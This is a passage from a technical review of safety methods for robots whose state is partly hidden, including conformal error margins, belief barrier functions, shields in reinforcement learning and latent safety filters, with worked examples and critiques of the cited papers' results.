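1. The team records runs in which it knows the true state, and scores each run by the largest estimation error at any sampling time. A conformal quantile of these scores gives an error radius $r$.
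2. It enlarges the radius to cover the moments between samples.
3. It enlarges every obstacle by the result.
4. It solves a reachability game in which the robot picks commands and an adversary disturbs the *estimate*, within limits computed from the radius and the sensor noise.
5. During operation, a safety filter enforces the resulting barrier condition by solving a small optimisation problem called a quadratic program.

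Playing the game on the estimate avoids most of the difficulties of hidden state, because the estimate is always available to the controller. The calculation has no more variables than with full observability. Only step 1 of the guarantee is probabilistic. If the other assumptions hold and the error stays within the radius at every sample, the robot stays safe throughout the run. The probability of a safe run is therefore at least $1-\alpha$.

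For step 2, the method assumes that an error $e$ grows at a rate of at most $L\|e\| + w$, where $L$ is a growth constant and $w$ a drift caused by disturbances and noise. At a time $\tau$ after a sample, the radius is then

$$r(\tau) = r\,e^{L\tau} + \frac{w}{L}\left(e^{L\tau} - 1\right).$$

Suppose the calibrated error is 0.20 metres, the growth constant is 0.5 per second, the drift is 0.1 metres per second and samples arrive every 0.1 seconds. Just before the next sample, the radius is 0.20 × 1.051 + 0.20 × 0.051, or about 0.22 metres.

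If the robot is 60 cm wide, a one-metre doorway leaves 20 cm on each side. The filter requires 22 cm, so it blocks the robot even when the estimate is off by only 2 cm. Sampling ten times as often would reduce the required margin only to 20.2 cm. At the original sampling rate, the calibrated error would have to fall to about 18 cm for the filter to allow any path through the doorway.

Each run's score is its largest error, so errors in a long aisle with few landmarks could determine the margin at the doorway, even if the robot localises itself well there. The team could calibrate the aisle and the doorway separately, but it would then have to divide the allowed failure probability between them.

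### A test with one trajectory

Jahanshahi and Chen tested the method on a simulated vehicle moving in a plane among round obstacles. The vehicle received noisy position measurements and had to infer its velocity. From 500 calibration runs with $\alpha = 0.05$, they obtained a radius of 0.0742 in the simulation's units, compared with obstacles of radius 2. The filter guided the vehicle through the gap between the enlarged obstacles to its goal over a 5-second horizon.

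They report that safety exceeded the guaranteed 95%, but they show only one trajectory and don't say how many tests they ran. That trajectory shows that the calculation works and leaves a usable path, but it is almost no evidence that the failure rate is below 5%.

The example also shows how much the radius depends on the distribution of the disturbances. The calibration runs used random pushes of up to 0.1 along each axis, which largely cancel out over time. The observer never corrects its velocity estimate from the measurements, so a steady push of 0.1 in one direction, such as a slight slope might cause, would make that estimate wrong by 0.5 after 5 seconds. Even without measurement noise, the position estimate would be wrong by about 0.22, three times the calibrated radius. Each push is within the model's allowed range, but the sequence is very unlike the calibration runs. So the game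 in step 4 is robust to any permitted disturbance of the estimate, but the margin it relies on is valid only for disturbances like those in the calibration data.

The published drift constant, 0.0146, also looks too small, because the permitted pushes alone can change the velocity error by up to 0.14 per second. This matters less in practice because the samples are only 0.02 seconds apart, so correcting the constant would add only about 0.01 to the margin.

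### What the calibrated guarantee still needs

The method needs known robot dynamics and a valid model of the robot's observer, including the constants $L$ and $w$. If the engineers underestimate these constants, the robot could leave the safe set between samples even when the conformal bound holds.

The method also needs the full state during calibration. A warehouse team could install temporary ceiling cameras to record the true positions of the robot and the people around it. Jahanshahi and Chen acknowledge that their method is limited to settings where such data are available.

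Finally, future runs must be exchangeable with the calibration runs under the same closed loop of robot, observer, policy and filter. Because a new radius changes the filter, the researchers recalibrated until the radius stopped changing. In their example, recalibrating made no difference because the commands cancel out of the equation for the estimation error. On a real robot, a wider margin could make the robot turn sharply more often, which makes the wheels slip and increases the error.

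Even with perfect calibration, the margin is drawn around the positions the observer has estimated. A 22 cm margin allows for an error of that size in a detected person's position, but does not account for a person the observer missed. If the calibration scores included missed people, the errors could be several metres, and a margin that large would leave the robot no room to pass through the aisle.

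### Filters that act on the whole belief

A belief contains more information than an estimate with a fixed margin, because it changes as the robot becomes more or less certain. Vahs, Pek and Tumova (2023), in *Belief Control Barrier Functions for Risk-aware Control*, define the barrier function on the belief itself. They use a Kalman filter, whose belief consists of a mean $\mu$ and a covariance, which for a single variable is the square of the standard deviation $\sigma$. For a robot that must stay to the left of a wall at position $c$, the barrier function is

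$$h_b = c - \mu - z_\delta\,\sigma,$$

where $z_\delta$ is about 1.28 for an allowed collision probability of 10% and 2.33 for 1%. When $h_b$ is zero, the probability that the robot is beyond the wall equals the limit exactly.

If the chance of hitting each doorpost is limited to 1%, the robot may enter the doorway with 20 cm of clearance on each side whenever the standard deviation of its sideways position is below about 8.6 cm. It can therefore enter after a good view of the doorposts but must wait after a stretch without landmarks. A fixed margin of 22 cm would keep it out in both cases.

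The filter also predicts how the belief will change. Between readings, the mean moves with the robot's commands and the covariance usually grows. Each new reading then changes both at once. The belief about a state with 6 numbers has 27 numbers, but the filter still solves only one small optimisation problem per control cycle. Vahs and colleagues ran it up to 1,000 times a second on a small quadrotor exposed to wind and changing sensor quality, and reported better safety than with filters that use only the estimated state.

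Two related papers, *Risk-aware Control for Robots with Non-Gaussian Belief Spaces* (2023) and *Risk-Aware Robot Control in Dynamic Environments Using Belief Control Barrier Functions* (2025), represent the robot's belief with particles because a Gaussian describes some beliefs poorly. For example, if a person is behind either the left shelf or the right one, the Gaussian's mean would lie in the middle of the aisle, where nobody is.

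### Safety at each instant and over a whole mission

The filter for bell-curve beliefs limits the probability of being unsafe at each instant, but this doesn't determine the risk of a whole mission. If the uncertainty concerns something that never changes, such as the exact position of a doorpost, the same 1% of possibilities may be dangerous throughout, and the mission's risk stays near 1%. If every moment brings a new, independent risk, the mission's risk keeps growing, as it did over the 100 steps of a crossing.

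Random drift lies between these cases. *Safety Under Uncertainty* (2023) defines a barrier function that limits the risk over a whole interval, using a result about the Wiener process, a standard mathematical model of such drift. The chance that the process crosses a limit at some time before $T$ is exactly twice the chance that it is beyond the limit at $T$. A robot that drifts this way and has a 1% chance of being past a wall at $T$ therefore has a 2% chance of having hit it by then.

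*Safety-critical Control Under Partial Observability* (Vahs, Verhagen and Tumova, 2026) extends belief filters to whole missions. Between sensor readings, the filter records each particle's closest approach to danger. It ranks the particles by this record and chooses a command that satisfies the barrier condition for all but the worst few. With 8,000 particles and a limit of 1%, the command must satisfy the condition for 7,921 of them and may disregard the other 79.

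This gives a limit $\delta$ for each interval between readings. Over $M$ intervals, the theorem guarantees a safe mission with probability $(1-\delta)^M$. With a 1% limit and five readings a second, as in some of the paper's simulations, that is only 60.5% for a ten-second mission. To guarantee 99%, the limit for each interval would have to be about 0.02%, and the filter would need at least 4,975 particles. (The paper's formula for choosing the limit contains a slip. It should read $1-(1-\delta_a)^{1/M}$, where $\delta_a$ is the risk allowed for the mission. The printed version, $1-\delta_a^{1/M}$, would allow 8.8% per interval here and guarantee a safe mission with a probability of only 1%.)

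The theorem also assumes that a new reading never turns an acceptable belief into an unacceptable one. Vahs and colleagues say they never saw this happen in their tests, but it would happen at the junction. Before the scanner reading, the chance of a person behind the shelf is 2%, so a filter with a 5% limit may disregard it and let the robot drive close to the shelf. An alarm raises the chance to 62%. If the robot is already close to the shelf, there may no longer be a command that protects enough of the particles, in which case the guarantee lapses.

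The method applies conformal prediction to particles that the robot's own model generates. The ranking accounts for the limited number of particles, but not for errors in the model. The proof also treats the particles as fresh samples, even though the filter has already chosen its command to suit them. This is the same mistake as calibrating on training data, though it probably makes little difference with thousands of particles and a command of two numbers.

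### Moving to gain information

A filter that only blocks dangerous commands can leave the robot stuck. With a 1% limit and a 2% chance of a hidden person, the junction robot would have to wait at the corner indefinitely. An empty scanner reading would lower the chance to 0.41% and let the robot continue, but it may first have to creep forward to where it can scan between the boxes.

The 2026 method adds an information controller for this purpose. An ordinary controller first proposes a command that would lead to the goal if the average of the particles were the true state. The information controller changes the command if the uncertainty is too high, and the safety filter can then override the result. The method measures uncertainty as the radius of a ball around the average that contains the true state with a chosen probability, such as 99%.

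The information controller relies on a *belief control Lyapunov function*. This score is positive while the robot is too uncertain, and some available command can always be expected to lower it. Vahs and colleagues use reinforcement learning to train a program to shrink the ball as quickly as possible. They prove that the negative of the program's value function has the required properties under certain conditions. One condition is that training finds the exact optimum, which it rarely does. In a small example with two particles, the score fell as required for 95% to 98% of the sampled beliefs, depending on the version of the requirement. Every simulated run still ended with a sufficiently certain belief.

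The researchers compared the full design with two planners for constrained POMDPs that search possible futures. In the "light–dark" problem, a robot moves along a line from an unknown starting position, and its sensor is most accurate at the edge of the forbidden zone. In the "antenna" problem, a robot moves in two dimensions and measures only its distance to an antenna. The table gives the results of 100 runs per problem, using the planner and time step with the highest share of fully successful runs.

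| Controller | Light–dark: reached goal | Stayed safe | Both | Antenna: reached goal | Stayed safe | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best POMDP planner | 66% | 79% | 56% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Goal controller only | 51% | 100% | 51% | 53% | 37% | 33% |
| Goal and safety filter | 51% | 100% | 51% | 5% | 98% | 5% |
| Goal and information | 100% | 3% | 3% | 97% | 41% | 40% |
| All three | 99% | 100% | 99% | 95% | 98% | 95% |

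Looking for information was very dangerous without the filter, because the most useful readings in the light–dark problem come from the edge of the forbidden zone. The filter without the information controller kept the antenna robot safe but nearly always prevented it from reaching the goal. The full design was safe in 98% to 100% of runs, far above the 60.5% that the theorem would guarantee for ten seconds, so the experiments support the filter more strongly than the proof does. Even 100 safe runs out of 100 only show that the failure rate is below about 3%.

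The comparison is somewhat unfair to the planners, which limit an expected cost rather than the probability of a violation and ran with settings from an earlier paper. But their results support using separate controllers. With one-second steps, one planner could plan far enough ahead to look for information, and it reached the light–dark goal in 90% of runs but stayed safe in only 35%. With steps of a tenth of a second, it could react to danger and stayed safe in 79% of runs, but it reached the goal in 66%.

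In a third problem, the robot could locate itself only by bumping into walls. Vahs and colleagues had to lower the required probability of safety to 90% per interval because the robot would otherwise not have moved. Over 50 intervals, the theorem then guarantees only about a 0.5% probability that the whole run is safe.

With a controller that first located the robot and then drove it to the goal, the robot travelled 7.5 metres on average and stayed safe in 97% of runs. Letting it gather information along the way cut the average distance to 4.2 metres with one setting, but only 88% of runs were safe. The robot also sometimes got stuck. In one run, the particles split into separate groups after a bump, and the direct route to the goal would have taken many of them through the forbidden area, so the filter held the robot in place until time ran out. Switching to the most informative direction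 after one second without progress freed the robot, but this is not guaranteed to work every time.

The hardware test used a platform that floats on air bearings over a smooth floor, to imitate a free-flying robot in a spacecraft whose cameras have failed. The platform had a map and detected impacts with a motion sensor. In one scenario, it bumped into the top wall after 12 seconds, passed through a narrow corridor and bumped again to confirm that it had reached its repair station. In another, it needed one bump from one starting position and three from a second. The filter ran 50 times a second with 8,000 particles. The information controller, trained only in simulation, worked on the hardware without retraining.

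These runs show that the method is fast enough for a real robot, but the paper gives no success counts for them. The platform also estimated its velocity from motion-capture data with added noise, and a robot with failed cameras would not have that data. Only the robot's own state was hidden, and nothing else in the room moved.

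## Safe reinforcement learning when the state is hidden

A program that learns by trial and error usually has to try a dangerous action before learning to avoid it. If part of the state is hidden, it may try that action many times without any bad result. Suppose the junction robot is learning how fast to pass the shelf, and a person is standing behind it in 2% of crossings. The robot has about an even chance of driving past at full speed 34 times before anyone is there. Until someone is, full speed earns the most reward and looks harmless.

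The policy also needs a memory, because the latest scan doesn't show a person who walked behind the shelf three seconds ago. Many systems use a recurrent neural network, which passes an internal summary from each step to the next. If remembering people rarely affected the reward during training, the network may never learn to remember them.

The safety cost that constrained learning methods need is also hard to measure. If the cost is computed from the robot's own scanner, driving too close to a hidden person is recorded as zero cost, so training can end with no recorded violations even though some occurred. Ceiling cameras would give the correct cost, but the robot still couldn't tell which crossings are dangerous and could learn only how dangerous an action is on average.

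### Shields that track the possible states

Carr, Jansen and colleagues, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2023), use a shield to keep the learning program from trying dangerous actions at all. The shield works as follows:

1. Engineers write a *partial model*. It lists the states, the actions, the transitions that can happen and the observations that each state can produce, but no transition probabilities or rewards. They also mark the forbidden states and the goal.
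2. The program of Junges and colleagues searches for *winning* sets of possible states, from which some policy avoids the forbidden states and reaches the goal with probability 1.
3. For each winning set, the shield permits an action only if every set that could follow it, after any possible observation, is also winning.
4. While the robot runs, a state estimator updates the set of possible states after each action and observation.
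5. The learning program chooses only among the permitted actions.

Suppose the robot is driving fast toward the junction, two cells before the corner, and the set of possible states includes "person behind the shelf" and "nobody there". If it keeps its speed, it will reach the last cell too fast to stop, and a person could then step out in front of it. The resulting set is not winning, so the shield blocks that action. The shield permits braking, because a slow robot in the last cell can still stop. From that cell, the robot can see behind the shelf. If nobody is there, the estimator removes "person behind the shelf" from the set, and the shield permits full speed again.

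If the shield only has to avoid forbidden states, the partial model may contain transitions that never happen in reality. These only make the shield more cautious, whereas a missing transition can make it unsafe. One sentence in the paper reverses this condition, but the formal definition is correct. If the shield must also guarantee that the robot reaches the goal, the model must contain exactly the real transitions, because otherwise the shield might permit actions that depend on a route that doesn't exist. Wrong assumptions about observations can also make the shield unsafe. If the engineers assume that the scanner never misses anyone, a single empty reading removes the hidden person from the set, and the robot may speed up towards them.

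A shield can't make the robot drive to its goal. The theorem guarantees that the robot will eventually get there if it keeps giving every permitted action a nonzero probability, but doesn't limit how long this takes.

### Training with the shield and then removing it

Carr and colleagues tested their shields on six small grid problems. In one, a robot with a limited range of vision has to escape from a faster robot and can use a turn to scan the whole grid instead of moving. Every shield took only a few minutes to compute. The researchers combined the shields with five learning algorithms and reported most of their results for REINFORCE, an algorithm that makes actions more likely if they led to high rewards. Each training run had 5,000 episodes, and an episode could contain at most one violation.

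They also tested whether an agent could start training with the shield and later do without it. In some runs they switched the shield off after 1,000 episodes, and in others they applied it with a probability that fell gradually from 1 to 0. The table gives the average number of violations over the six problems.

| Training method | Violations during training | Violations after training |
|---|---|---|
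| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield throughout | 0 | 0 |
| Shield switched off abruptly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Shield switched off gradually | 27 | 5 |

Without a shield, 63% of training episodes ended in a violation. After the abrupt switch-off, the rate was about 47% over the remaining 4,000 episodes. The agents had never taken a blocked action, so they had not learned to avoid such actions on their own. A gradual switch-off lets a few dangerous actions through while the shield still stops most of them, and the agent learns from the penalties.

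However, it can only learn this from violations, and 27 of them would be unacceptable if each were a collision with a person. The proof also doesn't apply once the shield is off, even if the record is good. The researchers suggest removing a shield when it is stricter than necessary and the forbidden states are "unfortunate but not safety-critical".

The shields also often made learning faster. In a maze with hidden traps, an agent moving at random crashed after about 12 steps on average. With the shield, it couldn't crash and reached the goal after about 47 steps. Rewards in these problems come only at the end, so an agent that survives longer finds them more often. Giving the agent the set of possible states without the shield also helped it learn, but didn't keep it safe.

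In the escape problem, the shield made little difference to the reward. A random agent reached the exit in 1% of episodes without the shield and 8% with it. Many of the actions that the shield blocked had only a very low probability of causing a collision, so an unshielded agent rarely collided when it took them. The robust shields of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues can allow such small risks, but they need a fully observed state.

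### Splitting a large problem into parts

The number of possible sets can double with every additional state, so shields soon require too much computation. In *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability*, Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu (2025) divide the model into parts and compute a shield for each. A warehouse team could treat each junction as one part.

Each part also includes every state that the robot could enter directly from it. The calculation for one junction therefore checks the first step into the next aisle but treats the robot as staying there forever, and the calculation for the neighbouring part covers later steps. During operation, each shield receives the states in its part that the robot might be in, and the robot may take only actions that all the shields permit. The researchers prove that no permitted action can lead to a forbidden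 state, provided the parts together cover every state and every possible starting point.

The theorem does not guarantee that a permitted action will always exist. For example, the robot may not know whether it is in part A, where the shield permits only swerving left, or in part B, where the shield permits only swerving right. No action then satisfies both shields, which is the same problem as with the person who may be on either side. The paper also describes a way of directing the robot from part to part towards its goal, but gives no separate theorem for this method.

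For each problem, the table shows the largest version that the earlier method solved and a larger version that only the new method solved within the time limit of about 28 hours.

| Problem | Largest solved whole | Solved only in parts | Time in parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze with traps | 257 states | 401 states | 27 minutes |
| Rover with limited fuel | 1,201 states | 4,609 states | 14 minutes |
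| Escape from a faster robot | 10,368 states | 16,391 states | 27 minutes |
| Intercepting a robot | 9,690 states | 49,235 states | 77 minutes |

The paper claims that the method handles environments "two orders of magnitude larger" than other model-based approaches, but its state counts support a factor of about five at most. The method also solved an even larger escape grid in 2.7 hours, though the paper gives no state count for that whole model. Even a factor of five is useful progress, because the number of possible sets grows much faster than the number of states.

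Agents with the divided shields had no violations. They reached the goal in 75% of training runs, compared with 90% for agents with a single shield and 25% for agents with none. After training, agents with either kind of shield reached it in 95% of runs. The violation counts for unshielded agents match those from 2023 even though the new study covers four problems instead of six, so they may not be new measurements. The researchers chose the divisions by hand, mostly by cutting the grids into quarters. They suggest that a program could look for groups of states with few connections between them.

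Fifty thousand states is still not many for a robot. If the junction has 400 floor cells, a model that tracks only the robot's cell and one person's cell has 160,000 states before speeds are included.

### Learning from images under a cost limit

Camera images have far too many possible values for someone to list the states by hand. *Safe Reinforcement Learning from Pixels Using a Stochastic Latent Representation* (Hogewind, Simão and colleagues, 2022) uses a learned latent state instead. Its method, Safe-SLAC, trains a network to turn recent images and actions into a probability distribution over a compact set of numbers. The network is also trained to predict later images from these numbers, which favors retaining information that the current image doesn't show.

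The policy then learns from the latent state under a limit on the expected cost. Safe-SLAC enforces the limit with a *Lagrange multiplier*, an adjustable weight on the cost in the policy's objective. The weight rises while the average cost is above the limit and falls while it is below. At the right weight, the policy that maximizes reward minus the weighted cost also meets the limit. This is the same expected-cost limit as in a constrained POMDP, so the policy can still take risks after some observations if it is careful after others. Both the latent state and the cost estimate are approximations that nobody has proved accurate.

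In *PIGDreamer* (2025), Huang, Wang and colleagues compared Safe-SLAC with newer methods on driving and pushing tasks. Safe-SLAC failed to learn two of the five tasks and clearly exceeded its cost limit. The researchers kept most of its original settings but made it repeat each action four times instead of twice, which may have put it at a disadvantage.

### Extra information during training

PIGDreamer uses *privileged information*, which is available during training but not when the robot is in use. In a simulator, this can be the exact position of every hazard. A real robot could get it from extra sensors, such as a thermal camera or touch sensors, that its developers remove after training.

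The method trains two world models, networks that predict how the situation will change after each action. One receives only camera images and the other receives the privileged information. The *actor*, which chooses the actions, receives only the latent state computed from images. Two *critics*, which estimate future reward and future cost, receive the latent states of both models. Most of the training then uses imagined sequences of 15 steps, in which the actor picks an action and both world models predict the next step. After training, only the image-based world model and the actor remain on the robot.

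A further step is to train the image-based latent state to resemble one computed from both images and privileged information. The robot at the junction might then learn that a shadow on the floor usually means someone is behind the shelf. But if neither the current image nor any earlier one contains a clue, this training can't supply the missing information.

**What the theorem shows.** Let $b(s)$ be the probability that the belief gives to state $s$, and $V^*(s)$ the best expected reward for an agent that always sees the state. Huang and colleagues prove that

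$$\sum_s b(s)\,V^*(s) \;\ge\; V^*_{\text{hidden}}(b),$$

where the right side is the best expected reward for an agent that has only the belief. The reason is that an agent that sees the state can choose a different action in each state, while the other has to choose one action for all of them.

If the robot that is too close to stop gets a reward of 1 for avoiding a person who is equally likely to be on its left or its right, the left side of the inequality is 1 and the right side is 0.5. The difference is how much more reward the robot could expect if it saw the state. But the robot has only its camera when it is in use, so it will hit the person half the time however it was trained. The inequality therefore doesn't support Huang and colleagues' conclusion that privileged information leads to better policies.

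Their conclusion that methods without privileged information underestimate future costs doesn't follow either. The proof uses the highest value over all actions, but a safe policy needs the lowest expected cost, which reverses the inequality. In the example, a robot that saw the state would have a collision probability of 0, while the real robot, which can't see it, has 0.5. For any fixed policy, an exact calculation gives the same expected cost with or without the privileged information.

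A more practical justification for the algorithm is that its critics can more accurately estimate the costs of the actions the camera-only actor actually takes if they are given the hazards' locations. In the experiments, however, privileged critics and predictors alone brought only a small improvement. Most of the gain came from training the image-based latent state to resemble the one computed with privileged information.

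**Rewards and costs.** The researchers set a cost limit of 2 per 1,000-step episode and averaged each run's results over ten test episodes. PIGDreamer's reported results on the same tasks differ across the paper's several comparisons.

| Task | Average rewards reported | Average costs reported |
|---|---|---|
| Car driving to a goal | 17.3, 17.4 and 14.5 | 0.43, 0.93 and 4.2 |
| Race car driving to a goal | 11.4, 11.0 and 18.2 | 0.83, 1.17 and 6.8 |
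| Point robot driving to a goal, harder level | 13.6 and 11.6 | 0.73 and 1.31 |
| Point robot pushing a box | 17.1 and 15.6 | 1.15 and 0.4 |
| Point robot pressing buttons | 6.0 and 9.6 | 2.01 and 12.5 |

In the comparison with the highest costs, PIGDreamer exceeded its cost limit in three of four tasks. It still did much better than four algorithms without a world model, whose average costs ranged from 25 to 39, though their limit was looser, at 25.

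On a second benchmark, with simulated ants and a humanoid, PIGDreamer's average reward was 10.7, compared with 4.5 for SafeDreamer, a similar method without privileged information. That is an improvement of 136%, but training took 28% longer. The extra information did not improve safety on these tasks. The average cost was slightly higher, at 4.6 instead of 4.2, and the humanoid's was above 10 with either method.

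An average cost below the limit also does not guarantee that any single episode is safe. Even if all ten test episodes had no violations, the zero-failure rule would only show that fewer than about 26% of episodes contain one. The limit applies only to the finished policy, so the agent may violate it any number of times while it learns.

How a method uses privileged information matters as much as having it. Huang and colleagues also trained a "teacher" policy that saw everything, then trained a camera-only "student" to imitate it. On the box-pushing task, the student's average cost was 12.4, compared with 1.15 for PIGDreamer. The student has to copy actions that depend on information it can't see, like a robot that copies human drivers but can't hear the footsteps that made them slow down.

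### Predicting the risk of each action

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Action-Conditioned Risk Gating for Safety-Critical Control under Partial Observability*, avoid an explicit belief. Their controller summarises a fixed number of recent observations and actions, and a network predicts from this summary how likely each available action is to cause a violation soon. Several critics also estimate the long-term value of each action. If $Q^+$ is the highest of these estimates, $Q^-$ the lowest and $\hat\rho$ the predicted risk, the controller scores the action as

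$$Q_{\text{gate}} = (1-\hat\rho)\,Q^+ + \hat\rho\,Q^-.$$

It then discards every action whose predicted risk is above a threshold and takes the highest-scoring action that remains. If none remain, it takes the action with the lowest predicted risk.

Suppose the critics' estimates range from 4 to 10 for driving on and are all 5 for stopping. At a risk of 20%, driving on scores 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 4 = 8.8. It would score higher than stopping until the risk passed 83%, so in this case the threshold provides nearly all the protection. If the critics all give the same estimate for an action, the risk has no effect on its score, even when they are all wrong.

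The researchers tested the controller on two navigation tasks and on simulated insulin dosing, where it could not observe meals. For insulin, it used the last eight readings, which cover 24 minutes, and a risk threshold of 25%. Ten virtual adults spent 82.0% of the time in the target blood glucose range, more than with any of the six other methods. However, they spent 4.2% of the time with dangerously low glucose, which is a more acute danger than high glucose, compared with 2.2% under PPO, a standard learning algorithm with no safety mechanism. The controller took 4 milliseconds per decision, compared with 62 for a planner that maintained a belief about the hidden state.

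The risk predictions agreed almost perfectly with values that the researchers later calculated from the simulated patients' actual glucose. But the researchers used the controller's own risk formula, so the agreement doesn't show that a predicted risk of 25% means a violation in one case out of four. The predicted risk was above the threshold in 48% of steps. If that figure refers to the chosen action, every action was above the threshold in about half of all steps, and the controller was relying on its fallback.

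In the navigation tasks, the controller reduced costs considerably compared with PPO, but it also earned less than half the reward.

| Task and method | Average reward | Average cost | Cost relative to the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving to a goal, PPO | 11.4 | 110 | 4.4 |
| Driving to a goal, risk-gated | 5.4 | 37 | 1.5 |
| Driving in a circle, PPO | 25.2 | 278 | 11.1 |
| Driving in a circle, risk-gated | 10.9 | 106 | 4.3 |

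It exceeded the limit in both. Liu and colleagues emphasise that it had the best ratio of reward to cost. A policy that collects twice the reward with twice as many collisions has the same ratio, so the ratio measures efficiency rather than safety.

The paper's theory bounds the error in the estimated values, not the probability of a violation. It assumes that older observations quickly become irrelevant. That may be reasonable for a meal eaten yesterday, but a person who steps behind a shelf can stay there for minutes. With a window of eight steps and ten decisions a second, the junction robot would lose all record of that person in less than a second. The theory also assumes that, with enough training data, the risk predicted from the short window approaches the true risk given the full history. This can hold only if the window already contains everything relevant to the risk.

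### Putting the margin into the reward

A collision penalty is the same whether the robot clears an obstacle by one millimetre or ten centimetres. If the reward also penalises every step, the best policy passes as close as it can. Hao (2026), in *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation*, studied what happens when the obstacle is larger than it was in training.

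The task was to move the hand of a simulated robot arm past two pillars to a target. The policy received the hand's position and velocity and the target, but no information about the pillars. It could learn their usual positions, which never changed, from the penalties during training. Their thickness and a random drift of up to 1.5 cm remained hidden. Hao added a penalty that starts 8 cm from a pillar's surface and grows as the hand gets closer:

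$$1.5\left(\frac{0.08 - d}{0.08}\right)^2,$$

where $d$ is the distance in metres. At 4 cm it is 0.375 per step, and at the surface it is 1.5. The pillars had a radius of 3 cm in training and up to 5.5 cm in the tests. The table gives the share of attempts that reached the target without a collision, averaged over 30 training runs.

| Radius in the test | With the distance penalty | Without it | Planner that knows the pillars |
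|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 cm | 94.3% | 92.5% | 90% |
| 3.5 cm | 94.3% | 69.3% | 90% |
| 4.0 cm | 94.3% | 32.9% | 90% |
| 5.5 cm | 89.4% | 9.5% | 90% |

With the penalty, the hand stayed 4.8 cm from the pillars on average at the training radius, compared with 1 cm without it. The policy can't detect a thicker pillar, so it follows the same path and loses 2.5 cm of that margin at the largest radius. Its paths were about 19% longer than those without the penalty.

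The difference between the two policies was not statistically significant at the training radius, so a test there would not have revealed it. Raising the collision penalty by a factor of 25 or 50 did not substitute for the distance penalty. The policy still succeeded at least half the time with the thickest pillars in only 3 of 20 such runs. Letting the policy see the pillars was not enough either. Without the distance penalty, it still hit the thickest ones in 83% of attempts.

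The experiment favours the method in some respects. The simulated hand could pass through pillars, and a step inside one was penalised only as much as four ordinary steps, so training without the distance penalty did little to discourage paths through them. Hao chose this setup because, when collisions ended the attempt, the policy without the distance penalty failed to learn. The test ignored collisions with the rest of the arm and included no constrained learning method for comparison. Training with pillars of many sizes might have worked as well, but Hao left it out because the larger pillars would then not have been new.

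The method suits a fixed workplace with uncertain dimensions, such as an aisle where boxes stick out from the shelves by different amounts. It can't protect a person who may be standing anywhere, because the policy must learn during training where to keep its distance. The margin also has no proven safety guarantee, and the arm still hit a pillar in 5.3% of attempts at the largest radius.

### What the benchmarks hide

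Researchers tested PIGDreamer and the risk-gated controller on Safety-Gymnasium, a collection of simulated tasks in which a robot drives to goals, presses buttons or pushes boxes and is penalized for touching hazards. How much of the state is hidden depends on which observations the researchers give the agent. The standard ones are simulated range readings of the direction and distance of nearby hazards, so an agent with them knows most of what matters for safety. With only a camera, as in the tests by Huang and colleagues, the agent can't see hazards outside its field of view and has to estimate distances and its own speed from images. It can often recover this information by looking around and remembering what it saw.

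The benchmark's simulator reports the cost of every contact during training, even contact with a hazard that the camera missed. It also uses the same rules to generate layouts for training and testing. An agent can touch many hazards in one episode and still finish, which is how average costs can exceed 100. Good results on these tasks are therefore weak evidence that an agent would be safe around a person who appears once in 50 crossings from a place that no sensor could see, or in a warehouse that has changed since training.

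The small grids that Carr and colleagues use hide much more. In the maze, the agent observes only whether it is standing on a trap, on the exit or on neither. The controller in the insulin simulator also lacks important information, since it learns of a meal only through its delayed effect on glucose.

Results from different papers are hard to compare even on the same benchmark. In Huang and colleagues' comparison, PPO with a Lagrange multiplier had average costs between 23 and 28 on the four tasks, close to its limit of 25. In Liu and colleagues' comparison, its costs on the two tasks were 90 and 265. The tasks differ, but such a large gap suggests that the amount of training or the settings differed too.

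### How the learning methods compare

Shields are the only methods here with a proof that covers safety violations, but they need the most detailed description of the environment. Methods that learn from images or short histories handle problems where nobody could write one.

| Method | What it must know in advance | Guarantee | Holds during training | Largest problem shown | Physical robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
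| Shield on possible states | Every possible transition and observation | Certain avoidance, if the model omits nothing | Yes | Grid with 10,368 states | No |
| Shields computed in parts | The same, and a division into parts | Certain avoidance, but a permitted action may not always exist | Yes | Grid with 49,235 states, and a larger one without a count | No |
| Latent state with a cost limit (Safe-SLAC) | A cost signal in training | None proved; aims at an expected-cost limit | No | Simulated driving and pushing from camera images | No, in the comparison by Huang and colleagues |
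| World model with privileged training (PIGDreamer) | A cost signal and a simulator or extra sensors in training | None proved; aims at an expected-cost limit | No | Simulated humanoid with a camera | No |
| Risk-gated controller | Examples of violations, a suitable summary of recent history and a risk threshold | None for violations | No | Simulated insulin dosing and two navigation tasks | No |
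| Distance penalty in the reward | Obstacle positions in training and a fixed layout | None | No | Simulated arm with two pillars | No |

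## Safety filters learned from camera images

If a robot arm lifts an open bag of sweets by the wrong end, the sweets spill. A person can easily recognise the spill in a photograph, but writing it as an inequality would require the position of every sweet and a model of how the bag folds. Barrier functions and reachability calculations need this kind of state. A *latent safety filter* instead does the reachability calculation on the latent state of a learned world model. The sensing condition then becomes a condition on a neural network, because the latent state must contain everything that safety depends on.

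### The parts of a latent safety filter

Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, build the filter from five parts:

1. An *encoder* compresses camera images and the robot's own joint readings into a latent state $z$.
2. A *latent dynamics model* predicts the next latent state after a given action.
3. A *failure classifier* $\ell(z)$ is negative if the latent state shows a failure, such as sweets on the table. It learns from recorded images that people have labelled as safe or failed.
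4. A *safety value* $V(z)$ estimates how close the robot will come to failure even if it acts as safely as it can from now on.
5. A *fallback policy* picks the action with the highest predicted safety value.

Before each action, the filter predicts the next latent state and its safety value. If the value is above a small threshold, the robot carries out the action. Otherwise the fallback takes over.

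The safety value satisfies

$$V(z) = \min\Big\{\ell(z),\ \max_a \mathbb{E}\big[V(z')\big]\Big\},$$

where $z'$ is the predicted next latent state. This is the Hamilton–Jacobi value function in discrete steps, with an average over the model's predictions. It gives earlier warnings than the failure classifier. In one simulated run, an arm knocked against two blocks. The classifier reported a failure only at step 28, when the blocks had fallen, but the safety value was already negative at step 14, when they began to tip.

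A latent state can consist of hundreds of numbers, far too many for an exact reachability calculation. Nakamura and colleagues therefore approximate the safety value and the fallback with reinforcement learning, using sequences generated by the dynamics model. The robot doesn't have to cause more spills during this part of the training, but there is no proof that the result is correct. Even an exact solution would be only as reliable as the recordings used to train the dynamics model and the classifier.

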